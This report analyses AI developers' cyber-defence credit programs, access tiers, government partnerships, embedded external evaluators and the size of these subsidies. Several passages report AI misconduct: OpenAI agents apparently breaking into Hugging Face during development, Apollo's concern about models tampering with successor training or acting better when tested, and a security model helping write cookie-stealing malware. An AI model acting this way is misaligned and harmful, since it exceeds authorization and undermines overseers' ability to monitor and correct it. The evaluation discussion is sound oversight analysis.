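| 21 August 2026 | Anthropic, Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million in credits | Organizations that help secure open-source software | Claude, version not specified | None stated |
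| Before 3 September 2026 | OpenAI, help for water systems | Up to $1 million in credits | States and utilities affected by attacks | API models and Daybreak | None stated |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion in subsidized access | Essential services, local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers | Daybreak models | Target of six months, to early March 2027 |
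| 2 December 2026 | OpenAI and AWS | Up to $25 million, at $50,000 each | Eligible AWS customers | GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 31 March 2027 |

Some of the rows may overlap, so adding them up could overstate the total. OpenAI's *Daybreak* put the company's commitment to open-source security at $17 million in credits and direct support by November 2026, and that sum may include part of the $10 million from February. It is unclear whether the December credits count towards the $1 billion.

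The December credits come through Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and pay for OpenAI's models on its Bedrock service. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Unveils $25 Million AWS Credit Initiative* described them as support for essential services. At $50,000 each, the money would reach 500 organizations. AWS charges $13.75 per million tokens read and $82.50 per million written for GPT-5.6-Cyber, an earlier OpenAI security model. At those prices, $50,000 would pay for a model to read about 2.4 billion tokens and write 200 million. That is plenty for a utility to check its own code and settings, but it has to use the credits within four months.

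### What the $1 billion covers

OpenAI described its largest pledge, $1 billion, in two ways on the same day. In one description, the money covers access, training, technical support and partnerships. In the other, it is all subsidized access, which OpenAI wants defenders to use up within six months. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* follows the second description, calling the pledge "credit against OpenAI's own products."

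Credits usually cost OpenAI less than their face value, whereas it pays full wages for an expert's time. A utility with two technical employees might prefer the expert's time to credits. OpenAI also did not explain how it counts a discount. If a bank buys $100,000 of model use at half price, OpenAI could record either $50,000 or $100,000 against its pledge.

OpenAI would have to provide about $167 million of subsidized use a month to use up $1 billion in six months. If each organization received $50,000, the size of the AWS grants, OpenAI would need 20,000 recipients to use the full $1 billion. When it made the pledge, it had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces for Daybreak, many of them security companies and other users outside the groups it now wanted to reach first. Recruiting 20,000 small organizations would be a large job even if they all wanted the help.

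Organizations apply through a web form, where they describe what they protect and how credits would help. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that registering interest does not guarantee funding or access to a model, and it promises no timeline. The program gives priority to the United States, although OpenAI said in September that it intended to include partner countries within weeks. On 23 September OpenAI offered Ukraine's government access to Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure.

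Small organizations are also the least likely to know what to do with a model's findings. OpenAI's pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) addresses this by training an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders to check which findings are real, decide which to fix first, and coordinate the repairs. MS-ISAC already sends threat warnings to its members, which include hospitals, schools and police forces, and helps them respond to attacks. The aim is to develop a method that MS-ISAC could repeat across its membership.

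A county that shares one technician among several departments could gain more from this than from a larger credit balance. OpenAI has not said how many organizations are in the first group, so it is hard to judge how close the pilot comes to the pledged scale. The company also holds meetings with utilities. Participants in the second meeting came from 40 states and the District of Columbia and together provide essential services to more than half of the US population, though Help Net Security pointed out that this figure is based on attendance, not on how many systems have been secured.

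Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* noted that many of these organizations also need more workers who understand the physical systems they defend. Training people to use the models doesn't fill that gap. A model may write a correct patch for a pump controller, but someone who knows the plant has to decide when the controller can safely restart.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

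Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen requests but leaves the refusals that the model learned in training. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained to do security work and to refuse less. Approved individuals and organizations can use either tier for authorized work.

Removing a general model's filters makes almost no difference for the most sensitive requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported an internal test of advanced tasks, such as getting around a login or combining several exploits into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of the requests with its filters on and 2.0% through Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model at the time, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

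These figures support the researchers who told TechCrunch that the remaining limits on Blue hold defenders back. They provide little evidence about everyday defence, because the test did not cover ordinary tasks such as reviewing code or investigating an incident. OpenAI gave no comparable figures for those tasks.

One of OpenAI's sample requests shows how much Red allows. The user asks for a Mac program that gets past the system's password prompts and decrypts the cookies stored by the Chrome browser. Stolen cookies can let an intruder into someone's accounts without a password. Of the four configurations OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to help. Six months earlier, the company had given credential theft as its example of a clearly malicious request that its models should refuse.

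Both positions can be reasonable. A tester hired by a company to imitate an intruder needs an intruder's tools, but the text of a request does not show whether a tester or a thief wrote it. With most of the model's refusals removed, protection depends on checking users beforehand and monitoring them afterwards. OpenAI verifies users' identities, restricts what they may do, monitors their use and requires legal declarations about it. Since 1 September 2026 it has also required individual users to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device that an attacker cannot copy by stealing a password.

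The company also warns that a model with fewer safeguards may itself misbehave. It advises customers to run security work in isolated environments and to have a separate review step check any action that needs extra permissions. This advice came after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

Red is better for some tasks but not others. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of finding and reporting flaws in a code repository, which OpenAI attributed to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did best on a hard test of writing exploits in a limited number of steps. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at turning known flaws into working exploits and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. All these results come from OpenAI's own testing, but they fit its advice that most defenders should start with Blue.

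### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level of access, which covered only Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three, all of which include the more capable Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes them as follows.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
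| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and rating vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit for organizations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, imitating attackers, writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

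Defense Access is fairly easy to get. An open-source maintainer can apply on her own with a paid subscription, a description of her security work and a government photo ID, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. She does not need a degree or an employer. Many maintainers do security work as volunteers, so requiring an institutional affiliation would exclude them.

A firm that tests clients' defences by trying to break in has to show more. For Red Team Access, it needs proof in its own name, such as a recent credit in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities for discovering one, or a recognized testing accreditation. A smaller firm with neither can offer at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and a redacted record of recent work. Approval covers only the firm's own code and systems, so it has to apply again for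 each service it sells that uses Claude on clients' systems.

Specialized Access is for teams that attack critical systems to test them. Applicants must show that they have authority to test those systems and explain which activities they cannot carry out in the Red Team tier. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government, but it moved existing Glasswing members into the top tier without a new review for current models. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify an operator, and Anthropic expects most critical infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access.

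Login rules get stricter with each tier because a stolen account would give a criminal the defender's model with the defender's permissions. Defense Access at first required a second login step and API keys (passwords for software) that expire within a week. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic requires a login method that fake websites cannot capture, and software must use short-lived credentials instead of API keys. Red Team Access adds company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks. Specialized Access also requires centrally managed devices with malware protection and a single company-wide login.

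These precautions are sensible, but a small utility may find it harder to meet them than to pay the bill. OpenAI's partnership with MS-ISAC might help with the setup in a way that credits cannot.

Anthropic also keeps records of what participants do so that staff can look for misuse. Organizations with confidential data may object, and Anthropic makes an exception for those already exempt from data retention for its strongest models. Amazon's Bedrock does not yet support the human review of safety warnings that Anthropic normally requires, so for now only exempt customers can use the program there.

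Some organizations will be refused access however well they document their applications. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company considers whether local law could force an applicant to hand over its access. It also takes more care with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, since they might put the capabilities to other uses. OpenAI counts defence organizations and law enforcement among Daybreak's users. The two companies therefore disagree somewhat about who is a defender, and neither definition comes from a public body.

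Applicants rejected by Anthropic can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It prohibits mass destruction of data, extortion and physical damage, among other things, under every tier.

### Permission without a subsidy

Most of the companies these programs have named are not on any list of credit recipients. In April, OpenAI announced the first four recipients of its $10 million and separately listed 17 companies that had signed up to support its access program. Eight were banks or investment firms, including Goldman Sachs and Citi, and most of the rest were technology and security companies such as Cisco and CrowdStrike.

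SpecterOps, a security firm on the April list, tried GPT-5.6-Cyber before its release. OpenAI quoted the firm's chief technology officer as saying that the model needed less than a day for tasks that earlier models had failed at over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI chose to publish this testimonial, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from greater skill and how much from fewer refusals. Even so, no amount of credits for an ordinary model would have produced the same result.

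Approved users normally pay the listed price. At AWS's rates for GPT-5.6-Cyber, the review described at the start of this report, in which a model reads two million tokens and writes 200,000, would cost $44, compared with $75 for Claude Mythos Preview. AWS customers also need to go through OpenAI's approval process, because an Amazon account alone does not give them access (*Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026).

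Anthropic's verification program likewise adds a permission to a paid plan. Subscribers to Pro, the cheapest eligible plan, have to pay extra to use Mythos at all. Enterprise customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, which returns findings without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic bills these scans as normal use. Glasswing members were to pay list price for Mythos Preview once the credits and the research preview ended.

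Money cannot buy approval, so the developers decide who gets it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The October tiers replaced some of that lobbying with published criteria. In April, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might be the ideal home for large security projects like this in the medium term. Six months later, Anthropic still ran the program, and the US government was involved in reviewing the highest tier.

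### How much have defenders used?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how much of its pledges defenders have used. On 1 December 2026, eight months after Glasswing began, Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* still described the commitment as up to $100 million in credits and gave no figure for use. In November, about a third of the way through the six months, OpenAI was still inviting organizations to register interest in its $1 billion. This doesn't show that use was low, but the $100 million and the $1 billion are amounts offered, and people outside the companies can't yet treat them as amounts spent.

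The best public figure for actual use comes from NATO, whose institutions used up to 300 billion tokens in a month through Daybreak. OpenAI counted "raw" input and output tokens, which probably includes text that the model reread many times. AWS charges a tenth of the normal price for rereading stored text, so the cost depends heavily on how much of the input was new. Assuming the model wrote 5% of the tokens, the bill at AWS's price for GPT-5.6-Cyber would be about $5.2 million if all the input was new and about $1.6 million if all of it was stored text. NATO may also have used cheaper models for much of the work.

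Defenders would have to use more than 30 times even the higher estimate every month to consume the pledged $1 billion in half a year. NATO is a large alliance with a dedicated communications agency, while most of the intended recipients are local governments, utilities, small banks and volunteers. OpenAI could still reach its target by signing up very many of them, or by having security contractors work for hundreds of utilities at once, but it would need to do so quickly.

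It is not clear whether NATO's use was subsidized. Dylan Browne, who runs NATO's communications agency, said in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026) that the agency would learn about token use and costs as it expanded, which would help it compare suppliers and decide what to buy. The agency therefore seems to be preparing to pay. If so, its token use is evidence that defenders want permission to use the models, but it does not show how quickly they use free credits.

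### Biology

Vaccines were one of Bostrom's original examples of protective technology that should arrive early. Vaccine researchers can run into safeguards much as cyber defenders do, because they may need to ask how a virus infects cells or escapes immunity, and someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous might ask the same questions.

In 2025, OpenAI set up special access for life science institutions, which lets vetted groups in fields such as biodefence use its models with fewer biological restrictions. Like Daybreak Red, this access expands what users are permitted to do. Anthropic's cyber tiers do not relax its biology safeguards. A drug company with Red Team Access can have Claude attack the company's own network, but its scientists would still face the usual safeguards when asking about a pathogen. However, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos 5.1 did cover sensitive biology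 research.

Legitimate requests are probably harder to verify in biology than in cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, a developer can ask whether the user owns the system or has its owner's consent, and Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the target has approved each test in advance. A virus has no owner who can give consent, so a developer has to judge the researcher, the institution and its laboratory safety instead. A leaked answer could also be used equally well against any population.

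Protective work also takes longer in biology. A software maintainer can sometimes publish a patch within days of learning about a flaw, while a vaccine needs laboratory work, trials and manufacturing before it protects anyone. A few months of early access to a model therefore covers less of the time biological defenders need, and model credits would cover a smaller share of their costs.

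## What access do governments and outside evaluators get, and on what terms?

AI developers use the word "partnership" for several arrangements with governments and outside organizations. Public employees may get the ordinary products at a discount. Government institutes and independent evaluators may get to test models, sometimes before release. Developers and governments may also jointly fund alignment research done by others. Testing is the most contested of these arrangements because it can reveal facts that a developer would prefer to keep private.

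### Half-price ChatGPT for public servants

On 10 September 2026, OpenAI and the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that negotiates purchases for the US federal government, announced an agreement that runs from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), the company waives its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month and charges half price for usage. State, local and tribal governments get the same terms, which makes about 23 million public employees eligible. GSA requires no minimum order or spending commitment, and each agency pays for its own use.

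Whether this is a discount depends on the comparison. MeriTalk reported that under the previous agreement, from August 2025, a federal agency paid $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise. That offer expired on 30 September 2026, so an agency that had come to use ChatGPT heavily could face a much larger bill at half price than it had paid before. A GSA official said the early deals let agencies try the technology before a lengthy purchase, and called paying by use the next logical step. OpenAI's competitors made similar offers, such as xAI's price of $0.42 per agency for its Grok models until March 2027 (GSA, 2025). The low prices resemble a free trial, which a company would have reason to offer even if it cared nothing about safety.

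Little of the agreement concerns safety work. OpenAI gave five examples of what public servants had done with its tools, and only one was about cyber defence. In the other four, Georgia's tax department cut the time to digitize a form from as much as two weeks to 15 minutes, North Carolina's treasury looked for unclaimed property, health officials sped up literature reviews, and a national laboratory developed a preliminary fusion model. These four uses may be good uses of public money, but they don't make AI safer or software harder to attack.

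Under Daybreak, the protective part of the agreement, OpenAI approves every verified government body for the Blue tier, at half price and with training. Automatic approval may help more than the discount, since a county doesn't have to make a case for access. Government teams can also request the Red tier, but at the standard price. OpenAI presented the agreement as building on its $1 billion pledge to defenders but did not say whether half-price government use counts towards it.

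### Testing models before release

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both formerly called AI safety institutes, test frontier models. In August 2024, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after their release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades companies on safety, that it had worked with both government institutes and with private evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). For o3, outside assessors received early versions as well as the final release candidates.

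Testers who get an early version of a model can report problems while the developer can still train them away. Versions without safeguards, which Anthropic has given to government testers, show what a model could do for someone who got past the filters. Testers also need the version with safeguards to learn whether anyone can get past them.

Government testers are better placed to get access to frontier models than academics with credits, but their access is not guaranteed. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and advertises "priority access to top models" to recruits, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. But Anthropic kept its latest Claude model out of the UK's pre-release testing in 2026, eWeek reported.

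Outside evaluators have gained access faster than they have gained the right to publish. When METR's staff tested GPT-4 and an early Claude before release, they worked under confidentiality agreements, had no right to disclose what they found, and did not have enough access for a proper evaluation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored the models. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, but it needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public information.

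METR designed that exercise to be repeated periodically and to cover a whole company, rather than a single model just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this approach because a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every place it runs, and testing the model alone cannot reveal gaps in those procedures. Models may also notice that they are being tested and behave better than usual. Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but its main example is hard to dismiss. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still developing and testing them, so a check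 on the finished product would have come too late.

The investigation of that attack also showed that access is much less useful without enough time. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit first had two days on site at OpenAI, and later visits brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output often missed important details, was wrong or overconfident, or was very hard to understand.

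### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside its offices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made the same promise, pledging "employee-like access". Later that month both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious users or reveal trade secrets. Evaluators are supposed to solve this by examining the private evidence and publishing reasoned conclusions about it. This works only if readers can trust that the company did not shape the conclusions, so the rules on publication matter as much as the rules on access.

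Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026). They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their findings. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators published. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

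Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. It is developing three levels, and METR is on the highest. Evaluators on the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish, so the company could keep an unwelcome finding from the public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at this level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider moving SecureBio up after the review. Evaluators on the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

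Money can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which put its specialist AI business, Faculty, in charge of the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A nonprofit with its own funding avoids the problem. METR, for example, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but most evaluators are unlikely to raise that much.

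OpenAI named its evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). The terms differ considerably between evaluators, even when the same company grants access.

| Evaluator | Host | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments | Six staff with access like that of the company's risk teams | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute |
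| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological risks | Narrowly defined review | Needs approval |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months; selected models and data; approved employees | As above; claims based on employee conversations need confirmation |
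| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, at least one internal; unedited reasoning | As above; nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and correcting training runs | "Deep access", not defined further | Will publish findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

Under a pilot with OpenAI, Transluce will get material that no credit program offers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists selected internal evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI pays for the computing. Transluce can ask for more as it works, and OpenAI decides each request. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.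 It can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

Transluce wrote that these terms are not comparable to employee-like access. The rule on internal models is an important limitation, given Apollo's argument that the most serious risks may arise before release. If Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives its users, the committee will learn about it but the public will not.

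The terms also let Apollo's evaluators speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for part of a training run, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what. Engineers may not approach Apollo at all if they expect OpenAI to hear about the conversation.

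Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, also pointed out that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. Korbak had been the technical contact for evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knew how such access worked in practice, though he may have a grievance over his firing.

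Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, took a more favourable view, though he agreed that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. He welcomed credible evaluators doing valuable work that nobody had forced OpenAI to allow. He was least convinced by Goodfire's role, which he thought looked like contract work. He cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

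OpenAI does have reason to be cautious. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's API keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but every organization that holds a developer's secrets is another target. Working on the developer's premises and devices, as the Transluce team will, reduces that risk. Security is a weaker justification for limiting which employees an evaluator may talk to, since the evaluator already works on site under a confidentiality agreement.

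### The Alignment Project

Developers also fund government-run research programs. The largest example here is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, when it announced its first grants in February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Canadian and Australian government bodies, and several philanthropic funders also contributed.

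The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. After expert reviewers and a moderation board had assessed the full proposals, it funded 60, fewer than one in 13 of the original applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, averaging about £450,000 if the 60 projects received the whole £27 million. Grants of this size let researchers hire people and buy far more computing than a $1,000 credit grant would cover. At the launch, the UK government also promised up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon, and the institute can offer grantees API credits for using models.

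Some of the funded work needs little access to a frontier model. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues are using the theory of incentives to study how to design rules for AI systems, including what a system should remember and forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, hoping to predict and steer what kind of model training produces. They need computers to train models on, so cloud credits are more useful to them than API credits. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

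The arrangement also puts some distance between researchers and the companies whose products they may criticize. OpenAI judges applications to its own credit program, whereas the British institute and its reviewers judged applications to the Alignment Project. The companies still influence how much money is available. The institute first said that a second round would open in the summer of 2026, but later said it was unlikely to run a similar program that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

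### Public computing for researchers

Governments can also pool computing resources and allocate them to researchers. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which combines computers, data and software from federal agencies with contributions from companies. OpenAI offered the pilot up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. Anthropic offered API access for ten researchers working on climate change, so company contributions to public research computing don't always support safety research.

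OpenAI's offer would cover 1,000 of its usual $1,000 grants, but only about 16 projects with the computing budget of an Anthropic fellow. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications in one round, which suggests that far more researchers want resources on that larger scale than the offer could support.

### Who can withdraw, and what the law requires

Under the GSA agreement, OpenAI has committed to its discount until the end of 2028, but agencies have not promised to buy anything. They can stop using ChatGPT at any time, although an office that has reorganized its work around it may find that difficult when the price next changes.

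Outside evaluators' access is much less secure. A developer can refuse their requests, reject their staff or decline to renew a pilot. Their main protection is the right to tell the public what happened. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as an essential part of Apollo's agreement. An evaluator can also withdraw, and a developer that had publicized the evaluator's work would then face questions about why. This threat is strongest from a well-funded, well-regarded organization such as METR, and weak from one that depends on the developer's money.

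The White House Accord is voluntary, so it does little to change this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report how far third-party evaluators took part in their catastrophic risk assessments, but a company that used none could comply by saying so. California has also sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents involving a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can order a company to produce documents, a power embedded evaluators lack.

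The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks. It also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself when the information it has received is insufficient or when it is investigating such risks. For these evaluations, the Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts. This power does not give METR, the British institute or university researchers their own right to see a model.

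## How large are the subsidies beside commercial use?

OpenAI's $1 billion pledge to cyber defenders, valued at list price, equals about 4% of the company's sales over six months, the period in which it wants defenders to use the money. Anthropic's $100 million for Project Glasswing equalled about a third of 1% of its annual sales at the time of the pledge. Both companies probably give up less than these amounts, because serving a model costs less than its list price and defenders may leave some credits unused. Credits for alignment researchers are far smaller.

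### Pledges as a share of sales

OpenAI is a private company, and Anthropic was one until November 2026, so most published figures for their revenue are run rates, meaning recent revenue, often a single month's, scaled up to a full year. Run rates need dates because these companies grow quickly. Anthropic's run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026, according to a company statement in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026). By the end of October it was about $81 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, which drew on the company's disclosures to investors.

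To spend $1 billion in six months, OpenAI would have to provide subsidized use at an annual rate of $2 billion. That is about 5% of its revenue run rate, using the reported figure closest in date to the pledge. Unnamed people told Bloomberg in August that the run rate was more than $40 billion, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026).

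Later reports disagreed about the run rate. On 29 September, one unnamed source told Reuters that it was approaching $70 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*. That would lower the share to just under 3%. The Financial Times then reported that the run rate was close to $50 billion at the end of September, based on documents shared with OpenAI's financial backers. That figure makes the share 4%.

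The two revenue figures count different things. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026), a person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher figure included gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other companies, to help investors compare OpenAI with Anthropic. Mint's *OpenAI’s Revenue Run Rate Nears $50 Billion, Less Than Reported* (2026) attributes part of the difference to how sales through cloud providers are counted. So 3% is probably the better figure for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, and 4% for judging how much of its own income OpenAI is offering.

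The share was still 4% at the end of November, when OpenAI's run rate remained $50 billion, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The share is similar for revenue already earned. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which also relies on an unnamed source, reports $10 billion in revenue for the three months to September. Three months of the pledge would be $500 million, or 5% of that revenue.

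Anthropic set no period for its Glasswing credits, which last as long as the research preview of Mythos Preview. Spread over a year, $100 million is 0.33% of the April run rate. If defenders used all of it in six months, the share would double to 0.67%. But Anthropic's sales soon outgrew the April run rate. Revenue was $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $16.96 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, a Reuters report in The Standard on Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator. The $100 million is 0.35% of the $28.5 billion total for those six months.

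The Glasswing credits were a fixed pledge, so as Anthropic's sales grew, their value fell from about 29 hours of sales at the April run rate to about 11 hours at the October one. The program's membership roughly quadrupled over the same months.

| Pledge | Run rate used | Pace of the pledge over a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, $10 million, February 2026 | Over $20 billion, end of 2025, from its finance chief | $10 million, if spread over a year | 0.05% |
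| Anthropic, up to $100 million, April 2026 | Over $30 billion, April, company statement | $100 million, if spread over a year | 0.33% |
| Anthropic, $35 million, August 2026 | $65 billion, end of July, press report | $35 million, if spread over a year | 0.05% |
| OpenAI, $1 billion, September 2026 | About $50 billion, end of September, investor documents | $2 billion | 4% |
| OpenAI and AWS, up to $25 million, December 2026 | $50 billion, end of November, unnamed sources | $75 million, over four months | 0.15% |

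OpenAI's September pledge is far larger than the others, both in dollars and relative to revenue. The company's revenue run rate roughly doubled between the end of 2025 and August 2026, while its largest pledge to defenders grew a hundredfold.

Usage-based revenue is a better comparison than total revenue, because credits replace API bills and a large part of both companies' income comes from subscriptions. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's total revenue was $33.2 billion, with usage-based revenue up $24.2 billion from a year earlier and subscription revenue up $6.5 billion, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Usage-based revenue was therefore between $24.2 billion and $26.7 billion. The Glasswing credits are about 0.4% of that, compared with 0.3% of total revenue. The difference would be larger for OpenAI if ChatGPT subscriptions and advertising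 make up more of its income, but the reported run rates do not list these separately.

### What the money buys

At Claude Mythos Preview's list price of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, the $100 million in Glasswing credits would buy 4 trillion tokens read or 800 billion written. Real work needs both. A small review that uses 2.2 million tokens costs $75, so the credits would pay for about 1.3 million such reviews. These would use about 2.9 trillion tokens, or nearly ten months of use at the highest monthly figure OpenAI has given for NATO.

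The same review costs $44 with GPT-5.6-Cyber, so OpenAI's $1 billion pledge would pay for nearly 23 million reviews, or about 450 for every community water system in the United States. No utility needs that many reviews of the same settings, but a thorough search of a large program costs far more. OpenAI's search for flaws in the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, so the pledge would cover about 830 searches of that size. Linux is unusually large, and most open-source projects would cost much less to search.

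So if defenders really can spend the whole $1 billion, the supply of tokens is unlikely to be what limits them.

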